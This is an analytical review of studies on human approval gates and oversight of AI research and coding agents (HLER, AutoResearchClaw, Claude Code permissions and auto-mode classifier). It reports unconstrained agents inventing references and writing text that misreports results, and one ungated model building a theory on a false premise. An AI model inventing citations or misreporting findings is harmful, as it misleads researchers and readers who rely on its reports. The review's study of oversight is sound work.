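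POPPER, a program that already does part of what Fa and Culjak want, designs a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines their results in a way that limits the overall false positive rate. In a comparison with PhD-level bioinformaticians, it performed about as well in much less time. But it only analyses existing databases. Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis of the same data often just adds plausible stories, and that agents will eventually need to design new physical experiments that can distinguish between competing explanations.

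A weakness of self-refutation is that an agent can choose tests its claim is sure to pass. Fa and Culjak also suggest that journals require a runnable copy of every analysis and encourage reviewers to use their own agents to try to break it. This seems stronger than self-refutation, because the agent defending the claim would not choose the tests.

### Can a person's objection stop the work?

In Lara, an unanswered attack leaves a claim defeated, so a developer could block publication of any paper whose main claims are defeated until somebody answers the objections. The developer would have to add this rule, because Lara's checker returns its success signal for any well-formed program, even one whose central claim is defeated. A publishing system that checked only this signal would still publish the paper.

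At HLER's human gates, the lead researcher can stop the work by refusing a strategy or a finished paper. As described, though, this veto does not require the researcher to say which step is wrong or the agent to answer, and there is no rebuttal path. In NORA and on the SIMS instrument at Oak Ridge, by contrast, the agent raises the problem, and the work waits for a person to resolve it.

The tests of Lara, DIAGPaper and AutoResearchClaw's panels did not involve people filing objections to live research. They give no figures for how often a scientist would file one, how long an answer would take, or how often the answer would change the claim. Rahman and colleagues studied real people, but they set up every dispute in advance, so the judges never had to decide whether a claim was worth challenging.

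## Do human gates reduce the number of faulty results?

The main experimental evidence that human gates help comes from HLER, the economics system with gates for the research question, the identification strategy and publication. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a version that had no gates. Experts found critical failures in 72% of runs without gates and 16% of runs with them.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two versions also differed in who wrote the analysis code, and a study counted as a success if a person refused to publish it. Human gates may therefore explain much less than the full gap between the two percentages, and part of their effect is filtering out bad studies rather than producing better ones.

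### The experiment

The main experiment had 200 runs, 100 with each version, split equally among four datasets. UK Biobank holds health data on about 500,000 people. The China Health and Nutrition Survey (CHNS) has followed households since 1989, and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS) covers adults aged 45 and over. The fourth, CMGPD-Liaoning, comes from Qing dynasty population registers, whose conventions a language model has probably rarely seen.

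In the constrained version, a person made the decision at each of the three gates, and fixed scripts built the data and estimated the effects. In the unconstrained version, the model wrote that code itself, and the software moved from stage to stage without human approval. Both versions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the reasoning agents they shared.

Three experts in economics or quantitative social science rated every run as a pass or a fail on three criteria, and the majority decided. The criteria were whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the output was consistent, meaning that the text matched the estimates and the references were real. The experts' average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues fixed the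 design, criteria and main hypotheses before collecting any data.

| Result | Constrained (100 runs) | Unconstrained (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Consistent output | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

The constrained version failed less often on all four datasets. Zhu and colleagues had used a mathematical model of attention to predict that the gain would be largest on the data least familiar to the language model. They roughly estimated familiarity by counting the search results for each dataset's name in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

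| Dataset | PubMed results | Constrained failures | Unconstrained failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 52 points |
| CHNS | 15,772 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 56 points |
| CHARLS | 5,175 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 44 points |
| CMGPD-Liaoning | 2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 22 of 25 (88%) | 72 points |

Of the four datasets, only the Qing registers fit the prediction. The unconstrained version did unusually badly on them, while the constrained version did about as well as it did elsewhere. CHARLS appears in far fewer papers than UK Biobank or CHNS, yet it had the smallest gap between the two versions.

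The raters also assigned each failed run to its most serious type of failure:

| Main type of failure | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible question | 4 | 17 |
| Data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| Identification | 5 | 15 |
| Invented references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that misreports the results | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 72 |

In the data processing row, each version had one failure, even though this is the step where fixed scripts replaced the model's own code. Zhu and colleagues read this as confirmation that fixed code is reliable, but by this count the model's code was just as reliable. The scripts may have helped in other ways, for instance by making it harder for the text to report a coefficient that no regression had produced. The table can't show whether they did, because it lists each run under only one type.

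It is also unclear why invented references fell from 21 to 3. The fixed scripts don't check references, and the first two gates come before the paper exists. Perhaps the person at the publication gate noticed the invented references and rejected those papers, which would have removed them from the count of failures.

### Gates or fixed code?

To separate the effects of the human gates and the fixed code, Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more studies on CHNS and CHARLS, 20 for each of the four combinations of gates on or off and fixed code on or off. They report the failure rates but no significance test for the gates alone. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability (p) of a difference in failure rates at least as large as the one observed if the gates had no effect.

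| Analysis code | Failures with gates | Failures without gates | p for gates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.48 |
| Written by the model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.20 |
| Both rows pooled | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 0.11 |

Failures were less common with gates in both rows, but none of the three differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The pooled difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point worse to 41 points better with gates. Gates may well have a large effect, but these data are also consistent with no effect.

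The evidence for fixed code is stronger. Failures fell from 23 of 40 runs to 11 of 40 when scripts replaced the model's code (p = 0.012 by the same test). If only one of the two features explains the main result, it is more likely to be the scripts, based on these numbers.

Zhu and colleagues also see signs that the two features strengthen each other. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, 10 more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately (15 and 25). Those 10 points amount to two runs out of 20. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory, but a difference of two runs seems too small to support even a tentative claim.

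A test of gates alone would need to be larger. If the true effect is 20 points at these failure rates, a study would need around 100 runs with gates and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The model fees for 200 runs would be about $300 at most, so the main cost would be the gatekeepers' and raters' time.

HLER's gates came with software agents as well as fixed code. These agents handle approval at each gate, and the unconstrained version left them out. Zhu and colleagues do not say what the agents contributed. A warning from one of them could have prompted some of the decisions credited to a person.

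An automatic audit of the dataset may explain some of the gap in feasible questions. In the first HLER paper, Zhu and Wang compared questions that the model proposed after such an audit with questions it proposed from only the dataset's name and a broad topic. With the audit, 69 of 79 questions (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) without it. These rates are close to the 83% and 37% in the later experiment, although no human choice separated the two sets of questions in the first paper. The later paper does not make clear whether the unconstrained version received the same audit. If it did not, the audit could explain much of the gap.

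### When a refusal counts as a success

Zhu and colleagues count a run as a failure only if a faulty output was approved or moved forward. They count it as successful containment if the lead researcher found a flaw and refused publication. This makes sense for measuring how much bad research gets out, but readers can learn little from it about how good the research was.

For example, the lead researcher stopped the study of rural health insurance and inflammation at the publication gate. The difference in trends before the scheme was four standard errors from zero, and a joint test of the earlier years confirmed the problem. Early drafts suggested that a restricted sample might fix it, and only later rounds of automated review called it fatal.

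This run counts as a success in the results. The refusal kept a false causal claim from circulating, but it did not improve the study. The case is also weak evidence that the system needed a person, because a fixed rule blocking any study that fails the trend test would have stopped this one earlier.

The published percentages imply at least 19 such refusals among the 100 constrained runs. Of those runs, 35 failed the identification criterion, but only 16 counted as failures. The scoring rule counts any approved study with an identification defect as a failure, so at most 16 of the 35 could have been approved, and the rest must have been stopped.

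This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of refusals. The true number could be higher. Identification was the main problem in only five of the 16 counted failures, and if the other 11 had no identification defect, the gates stopped 30 such studies. The inference also assumes that the raters applied the rule as written, but they may have let some papers through because the claims had become modest enough.

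Another published case shows how that could happen. HLER used CHARLS to study whether health insurance for urban employees increased older people's use of outpatient care. People in the data often changed insurance when they retired, and poor health can cause retirement, so the analysis could not isolate the effect of the insurance. HLER used random forests to adjust for other differences between people, but this could not solve the problem. Early drafts claimed a causal effect, while the final one reported only an association and weakened its policy advice. A rater could therefore fail the study on causal identification and still find no critical defect in its final claims.

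If the figure of 19 is right and we count every defective run, including those a person stopped, the constrained version was faulty in at least 35% of runs and the unconstrained version in 72%. The research itself therefore improved by at most 37 percentage points, and filtering out faulty runs accounts for at least 19 of the 56 points in the headline gap.

Readers of the approved papers would also see a failure rate above 16%. At least 19 runs were stopped, so at most 81 were approved, and 16 of those were faulty, which is a rate of at least about 20%.

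Under this scoring rule, a gatekeeper with no judgement could still lower the failure rate. If someone refused half of the 100 unconstrained studies at random, giving a flaw as the reason each time, only 36 faulty studies would get through on average. The failure rate would halve without any improvement in the research or any skill in choosing what to stop. Nothing suggests that HLER's gatekeeper acted like this, but the failure rate alone can't rule it out.

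The same problem affects the 80-run test, because only runs with gates could earn credit for a refusal. Some or all of the 20-point difference could therefore come from filtering. At the early gates, a reviewer can improve a study by choosing a question the data can answer or sending back a weak strategy, while the publication gate mostly determines whether anyone else will see it. Separate counts of what happened at each gate would show whether the difference came from better studies or from filtering, but Zhu and colleagues do not publish them.

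### What the raters knew, and what nobody measured

Zhu and colleagues describe the raters as blind to which version produced each run, but this is hard to reconcile with the design. The raters evaluated gate decisions as well as outputs, and some constrained records end with a documented refusal by a person. Such a refusal could never happen in the unconstrained version, so any rater who saw one knew which version produced the run.

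Blinding could still have worked for the finished papers if the team removed the gate records and any telltale formatting from the fixed scripts, but Zhu and colleagues do not describe such steps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to strip identifying data from outputs, shuffle their order, and disclose when blinding is impossible. The raters' good agreement doesn't show that blinding worked, since three raters who had all guessed the version could still agree.

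Knowing the version probably affects judgements about whether an identification strategy is credible more than judgements about missing variables or nonexistent references, which are easy to confirm. Credibility depends more on the rater, and it was also the criterion on which the constrained version did worst.

Zhu and colleagues do not say who made the decisions at the gates or how many people took part. The 140 runs with gates, including those in the smaller test, could have involved up to 420 decisions. If the gatekeepers belonged to the research team, they knew what the experiment was meant to show and may have been more careful than an ordinary user would be.

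Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured how long these people spent at a gate or which information they looked at. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell how much different researchers would disagree about the same study. A result that depends on one unusually careful economist would be much less useful than one most economists could reproduce.

The number of sound studies the gates stopped is also missing. A wrong refusal deprives the researcher of a valid result, and if gatekeepers tend to doubt surprising findings, it could also bias which results get published. The headline rate does not count wrong refusals, so it would still be 16% if the gatekeeper had refused ten good papers along with the bad ones.

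### Other tests with live people

The HLER experiment appears to have no independent replication or published critique. Evidence from neighbouring fields is also limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of how people evaluate and run software agents, finds "only directional support" for human gates.

The closest follow-up, from the same team, is *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026). It describes a system that turns an economic puzzle into a theoretical model, in which nine automated gates flag problems and a person decides what to do about them. The team gave the same five tasks to this system and, as plain requests, to the same language model without it. A human economist and a language model each compared the resulting papers without knowing which system had produced them. Both preferred the gated paper on four tasks and the ungated one on the fifth. If the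 gates made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur three times in eight.

The individual tasks are more informative. In one, the team deliberately included the false premise that the US candy market is a monopoly. The ungated model accepted the premise and built its theory on it. In the gated run, a reality check flagged the error before the model's basic assumptions were set, and the researcher approved a change to competing firms. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether that researcher already knew the premise was false.

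Gating did worse on the task about education and China's household registration system. The ungated paper kept several mechanisms, including school quality, access to credit and barriers to migration. The gated paper reduced them to a neater model that still contained an inconsistent threshold. Its checks flagged the relevant assumptions but did not remove the decisive errors. The team at first preferred the gated paper because it was more polished, and changed its view only after the blind evaluation.

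As in the HLER experiment, the gated runs also had other advantages. They had a library of standard economic models, more expert attention, and 4.6 to 18 times as much of the team's usage allowance. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the gates and these other advantages.

An older comparison with live people had mixed results. In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a machine-learning research agent with a "co-pilot" mode. At the end of each stage, a person either let the agent continue or sent the work back with notes. Outside researchers gave the co-piloted papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for papers the agent had written alone. Both scores were well below 5.85, the average for accepted papers at the conference whose criteria these researchers used.

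Schmidgall and colleagues call the improvement significant but report no significance test. Their averages are all multiples of 0.125, which suggests that only about four people steered the agent, producing two papers each. Half of those papers were on topics the participants chose, so the topics also differed between the two modes.

The baseline of 3.8 is an average over three language models, while the co-piloted runs mainly used one of them, o1-mini. When the comparison uses only o1-mini, the overall gain does not change, because that model also averaged 3.8, but the gain on the narrower quality score, out of 4, shrinks from 0.75 to 0.45.

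The people who steered the agent were less impressed, rating the experiments in their own papers 2.38 out of 5, while other readers had given o1-mini's unsupervised papers 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to get the agent to carry out a person's exact plan. Someone with a clear plan may also judge the result more harshly than a reader without one. Either way, ratings out of 5 or 10 don't show how many papers contained a serious error.

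Automated judges are even less useful for this question. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a language model gave the same overall score, 7.0, to one paper written autonomously and one written with human guidance, but the papers were on different topics. Automated judges also tend to give higher scores than humans do. Schmidgall and colleagues found that an automated reviewer gave their unsupervised papers 6.1 out of 10 on average, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. *Agon* (2026) points to a similar gap for manuscripts by NORA, the spatial data agent, which scored 7.73 from language models and 6.01 from human experts. AutoResearchClaw's test of human guidance can't answer the question either, because its interventions were scripted.

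A much larger trial randomly assigned live people, though to a different task. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) put 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance.

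The human-only teams reproduced 94% of the results, the assisted teams 91%, and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors. This is good evidence that close human involvement helped teams using the ChatGPT of 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues treat the 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do. But the trial compared ways of dividing up the work. It had no gates, so it did not test whether a person with the power to stop an agent would use that power well. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a smaller randomised study of reproduction with a newer agent, five evaluators and 20 papers, but it too was designed to measure how much the agent helps people.

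Keeping people in charge does not guarantee that a gate will catch errors. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant had people in charge throughout and reproduced papers about as often as human-only teams, but they found significantly fewer major coding errors.

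## How many gates are enough, and where should they stand?

HLER's experiment compared three human gates with none, so it cannot show whether two would have done as well or a fourth would have helped. Liu and colleagues varied the number and position of the stops in AutoResearchClaw, the machine-learning system with 23 stages. In their test, guidance at six chosen stages led to better papers than approval at all 23.

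If that holds generally, a researcher could check less and get more from the checking. But no live person made decisions in any of the runs, and the margin is less secure than it looks from the averages.

### Seven ways to interrupt a run

The test ran each of ten machine-learning topics under seven modes. The mode determined which stages received a scripted intervention, which is guidance written in advance to stand in for a person's decision. Modes that covered the same stage used the same guidance there. Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance.

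The published acceptance rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper. CoPilot, the mode with six targeted stages, has a rate of 87.5% because seven of its eight valid papers were accepted, and the two topics that produced no valid paper were not counted. The last column below counts accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Stages that receive guidance | Valid papers | Mean quality of valid papers | Accepted, of 10 topics |
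|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages covered by Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
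| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The mean scores leave out failed runs too. Liu and colleagues count failed runs as zero in a separate test on physics, biology and statistics. If they did the same here, CoPilot's average would drop to 5.82, while Step-by-Step's would stay at 5.19 because all ten of its runs finished. CoPilot would still lead, but by 0.6 points instead of 2.1.

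### What early and late guidance repaired

Pre-Experiment guidance mostly made experiments feasible. For a topic on ensemble methods, which combine several models into one, the system had planned to test 240 combinations of settings. The script cut these to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. Yet Pre-Experiment guidance produced only one more accepted paper than no guidance. Liu and colleagues explain that the system can still overstate the results of a well-scoped experiment.

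Late guidance dealt with the overstatement by keeping conclusions within what the system had measured and having the papers include their limitations. Some of the strongest papers came from this mode, but four of its ten topics produced no valid paper. The guidance came too late to supply measurements that the experiment had failed to produce.

Early and late guidance seem to reinforce each other. Compared with Full-Auto, early guidance raised mean quality by 0.25 and late guidance by 1.05, while CoPilot, which has both, raised it by 3.24. That makes sense if a good paper needs both an experiment that answers the question and claims that match the results. However, CoPilot also received extra pauses from SmartPause, which stops a run when the system is uncertain. The descriptions of the early-only and late-only modes mention no such pauses, so part of CoPilot's additional gain may come from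 the pauses.

Gate-Only had three stops, the same number as each half-mode, but placed them both before and after the experiment. It got five papers accepted instead of three, and every run finished. Thorough had eight stops and got only three accepted. If it paused at the last stage of each phase, it shared only the hypothesis stage with CoPilot and missed the experiment design and the paper draft.

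These comparisons favour placing at least one gate before the experiment runs and another before its claims are released. They are weak evidence for any particular number of gates, since a difference of two papers in ten can easily be due to chance.

### Why would extra approvals do harm?

On matched topics, Step-by-Step's papers scored 2.16 points lower than CoPilot's. The scores should have been similar, because Step-by-Step includes all six of CoPilot's targeted stages and should have received the same guidance there. At most of its other stages, the script just approved the work.

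Liu and colleagues attribute this to approvals at unimportant stages, which they think "add noise without information". That could happen if the text of each approval enters the model's instructions and distracts it. They did not test the idea, for example by adding empty approvals to CoPilot runs. CoPilot might also have received useful guidance during its extra pauses that Step-by-Step did not.

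The usual worry about constant approval is fatigue, which this experiment could not detect because scripts do not get tired. Approving 23 stages might work even worse with a live researcher, or the researcher might catch errors that no script anticipated.

Chance is another explanation. Each mode had one run per topic, and the same system can produce very different papers from one run to the next. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as large as seven acceptances against five would occur about 65% of the time if the modes were equally good. For CoPilot's seven acceptances against Full-Auto's two, the figure is 7%. Both figures are rough because the test treats the runs as unrelated, although every mode had the same topics. CoPilot's lead of 3.21 points over Full-Auto on matched topics is more impressive, but Liu and colleagues report no significance test for it.

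The number of interventions is also unclear. The main text gives 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, while the results table gives 6 and 23. The extra pauses and repeated stages might account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it. CoPilot needed about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step by the table's counts, but about two thirds as many by the main text's, which is too many to call sparse oversight.

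On the cross-validation topic, where the automatic run produced eight identical results, CoPilot's script included an instruction to check that the results differed. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they wrote the scripts before or after seeing the automatic runs fail. If they wrote them afterwards, the experiment partly measured the value of hindsight. *Agon* contrasts these interventions, inserted at fixed stages, with a person who persistently challenges the work at both ends of every research loop.

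The two published scores for that topic came from the system's own final quality check, which is one of the stages where CoPilot receives guidance. If the other scores came from the same check, the guidance could have raised some of them more than it improved the papers.

AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* also describes a mode with more pauses than the one in the experiment. Its list of stages includes co-pilot pauses at 14 or more points, one of which is a required approval of the decision to proceed, refine the experiment or change direction. According to another passage in the guide, about 15 of the 23 stages run automatically, which would leave about eight. A user who chooses co-pilot mode may therefore get something quite different from the experiment's six targeted stops.

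### How much does guidance add to a good system?

Guidance plays a much smaller role in a larger test in the same paper. The test used 25 topics and assessed only the experiment stage, covering the code, whether it ran, and the analysis of the results. AI reviewers graded the work on each topic against a detailed list of criteria, and all the systems used the same language model.

| Score, from 0 to 1 | AI Scientist, version 2 | AIDE-ML | AutoResearchClaw, Full-Auto | AutoResearchClaw, CoPilot |
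|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.419 | 0.511 | 0.596 | 0.648 |
| Code development | 0.712 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.968 |
| Code execution | 0.442 | 0.415 | 0.562 | 0.578 |
| Result analysis | 0.261 | 0.336 | 0.442 | 0.523 |

CoPilot beat the AI Scientist by 0.229. Full-Auto, which had no human guidance, beat it by 0.177, or 77% of CoPilot's lead. Full-Auto also achieved 62% of CoPilot's lead over AIDE-ML, a system that searches for better machine-learning code. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from the system's design.

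Guidance added 0.052 overall, and nearly four fifths of that came from result analysis, which counts for half the score. Guidance made little difference to whether the code ran. This fits the ten-topic finding that guidance helps keep claims in line with the evidence. The two tests are compatible because the larger one did not grade finished papers and so gave less credit for help with the writing. But the jump from 4.03 to 7.27, quoted alone, overstates what guidance adds to the underlying research.

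Running the system again is another alternative to guidance. When Liu and colleagues tested the verification checks, the best of three Full-Auto runs per topic averaged 5.62, above the single-run averages for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step. But only three of the ten papers passed, so a few high-scoring papers must have pulled up the average. A run costs about $3 to $15 in model fees, so two extra attempts are cheap compared with an expert's time. However, choosing the highest score also favors papers that happen to suit the scorer.

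*PaperClaw* suggests that guidance matters most when a run stalls. One automatic draft stopped at a feasibility check and scored 3.0 out of 10, while a completed automatic paper scored close to a guided one (the paper gives its score as both 6.5 and 7.0). The team did not score a guided version of the stalled draft, so it has not shown that a person would have rescued that draft. AutoResearchClaw's results only partly support the idea. Gate-Only and Step-by-Step raised the number of valid papers from eight to ten, but CoPilot left it at eight and improved the finished papers.

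### Spacing the checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied with human participants when to check an agent's work, though on general computer tasks rather than scientific ones. They first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people usually confirmed the error, looked back for its source, corrected it, and had the agent redo the steps that followed.

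Checking late can waste a lot of work, while checking constantly takes time even when nothing is wrong. The team built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time. In the main experiment, 48 people used both this schedule and a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 39 people preferred them.

This is better evidence about live users than AutoResearchClaw's scripts can provide, but the main comparison was with a single check at the end, not with approval of every step. Time saved is also a poor measure of scientific quality, because a researcher can finish quickly by missing an error.

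In the preliminary study, six of the eight participants said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any moment. This is a reason to let the agent start the pause.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, approach the same problem mathematically. They ask where a person should place a fixed number of checks in a long task, and make three main assumptions:

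- the agent's expected error grows with each stage since the last check
- a check removes a fixed share of the error in the work it covers
- later checks cost more, because there is more to read.

If each check means rereading all the work so far, the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow, so checks tend to come closer together near the start. Suppose a person makes three checks, the last after stage 9. With gaps of four, three and two stages, the checks come after stages 4, 7 and 9, and the person reads 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 stages' worth of work. With the gaps reversed, the checks come after stages 2, 5 and 9, and the person reads 2 + 5 + 9 = 16. The expected error is the same in both cases because the gaps have the same lengths.

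The preference for early checks therefore comes from the effort of reading. If every check took the same effort and the last one stayed in place, evenly spaced checks would be best. The model doesn't account for early mistakes that ruin everything after them, though most researchers would probably give that as the reason for checking early.

Luo and Ding report that experiments on writing literature reviews and building web pages support their principle. Scientific studies fit its assumptions less well. In AutoResearchClaw's late-guidance runs, a check could not remove a fixed share of the error when the necessary measurements did not exist. There should also be a gate just before an expensive experiment, even if the previous gate was only one stage earlier. CoPilot targets stages 5, 8, 9, 14, 17 and 20, which match the important decisions rather than steadily widening intervals.

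### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues, the team behind HLER, offer a formula for how much attention a gate deserves. They divide a study into blocks of work, such as proposing questions or drafting the paper. For each block, the researcher has one unit of oversight effort and divides it between a gate for that block and general oversight of the whole workflow. The best share for the gate is:

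λ* = (1/ψA) × ln(χ n ψA / ψZ)

The symbols mean:

- **λ\*** is the best share of effort to spend at the gate, between 0 and 1.
- **ψA** is the productivity of effort at the gate.
- **ψZ** is the productivity of general oversight.
- **n** is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces for the block.
- **χ** describes how much the candidates vary in quality. A high value means they are similar, and a low value means that a few are much better than the rest.
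- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from a trade-off between general oversight and attention to the gate. In the model, general oversight raises the logarithm of quality by ψZ(1 − λ). Sorting and combining candidates lowers it by χ n e^(−ψAλ), which shrinks as the gate gets more attention. Moving a little effort to the gate therefore loses ψZ and gains χ n ψA e^(−ψAλ) per unit of effort moved. The gain falls as λ rises, and the best share is where the gain equals the loss.

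Suppose both kinds of oversight have a productivity of 3 and χ is 2. These invented numbers illustrate how the result depends on the number of candidates.

| Candidates (n) | Calculation | Best share for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln(2) / 3 = 0.23 | 23% |
| 5 | ln(10) / 3 = 0.77 | 77% |
| 20 | ln(40) / 3 = 1.23 | 100%, because the share cannot exceed 1 |

With these values, the best split gives the gate all the effort once there are 11 or more candidates. A more productive gate can need less effort. For example, with five candidates, doubling the gate's productivity to 6 lowers its best share of the effort from 77% to 50%.

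The best share of effort to give a gate is sometimes zero. Suppose the agent produces one candidate, χ is still 2, and productivity is 1 for the gate and 3 for general oversight. The formula gives ln(2/3), or −0.41, and since effort cannot be negative, the researcher should skip the gate. The same is true whenever χ n ψA is no greater than ψZ. The model therefore does not support putting gates everywhere, even though the same paper credits HLER's design with cutting failures from 72% to 16%.

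A system can count its candidates, but nobody has measured the two productivities or χ for a real research gate. The formula therefore predicts the direction of each factor's effect, but a laboratory could not use it to set a schedule.

The formula also leaves out the choice that busy researchers face most often, which is whether to spend an hour on the experiment design or on the final paper. It can't be used to compare the two because each block has its own unit of effort. The recommended share also stays the same however familiar the data is to the language model, even though unfamiliar data can make a gate more valuable in the mathematical model.

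The role of χ is also odd, because the model gives a gate more attention when the candidates are more alike, even though a wrong choice among similar candidates should matter less. This follows from how Zhu and colleagues define the sorting burden, and they have no data showing that real gates work this way.

### Steering as a cost

HLER's formula divides a given amount of oversight. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, want to reduce that amount. Their system, built mainly for machine learning theory, uses 23 specialised agents to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. They require high quality and write that "the objective function to minimize is the human steering burden".

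They estimate that getting from a strong idea to a solid manuscript with existing AI tools often takes about 1,000 prompts, and they aim for at most ten steers. A steer is a deliberate intervention that changes the direction, constraints or scope of a run, so the system's own checking and revision loops do not count. AutoResearchClaw's CoPilot mode would meet that target with six interventions per paper, but not with 19.

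Some gates are clearly worth removing. A researcher gains nothing from reminding an agent to finish a section or fix a broken file. In pAI/MSc, an automated reviewer looks for such faults, including placeholders, missing results and claims without evidence, and any one of them caps the paper's score at 4. Gates also delay a run by more than the minutes a person spends on them. AutoResearchClaw's guide estimates 30 to 60 minutes of human work per co-pilot run, but in its example a run pauses at 18:42 and waits until the next morning for an answer.

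It is risky to treat steering and checking as the same effort. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave people to judge novelty, correctness and faithful citation, and to decide whether to publish. Someone could steer a run ten times and then need two weeks to verify its proofs, but the target would count only the steering. A system could even meet the target by asking fewer questions and leaving more errors for the final reader.

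Abdelmoneum and colleagues have not yet tested whether pAI/MSc can reach ten steers without losing quality. They want repeated runs that log every human intervention, along with outside audits of citations, reruns of experiments and expert assessments of the theorems. *IDRBench* (2026) moves toward this kind of testing for agents that write research reports by comparing complete runs with and without interaction. It measures how well the report fits the task and how many turns and tokens (the units of text a model processes) the interaction used, though these counts don't measure how long a person spent thinking about an answer.

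## Do people use the controls they are given?

Even a well-placed approval gate adds nothing if the reviewer approves everything. The largest records of how people use these gates come from software development, where a company can log every approval its customers give. Research projects keep much smaller records, and few of them count refusals.

### Plans and single permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan covers a whole task, and the agent can present one for approval. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before each action, such as running a command.

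Many users no longer see permission requests. 62% of users have at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of those who used the command-line version had also written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files.

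Users have good reasons to dispute a plan more often than a single command. A plan covers the whole task and is easy to change because the work hasn't started. Some rejections are probably requests for a revision, which Anthropic does not count separately. Users also seem to care more about what the agent does than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

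Research agents have both kinds of gate. Approving a research question in HLER resembles approving a plan, while approving every command to a laboratory instrument resembles granting individual permissions. If the same habits carry over, scientists will examine the questions but approve the commands without checking them, though nobody has tested this.

The company had a reason to publish these numbers. On August 14, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews each action in place of the user. A 97% approval rate helps justify removing the prompts, and agents that run for hours unattended are good for sales. Auto mode returns to manual approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Future rejection rates will be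 hard to compare with the 3% because users will see fewer requests, and those will be less routine.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Users can also let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks how both habits change as people gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%.

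More experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, who have around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

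Closer watching is only one possible explanation for the rise from 5% to 9%. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action when prompted, so they have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and they may have been unusual from the start. The approval and interruption data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the February post had averaged about five a day.

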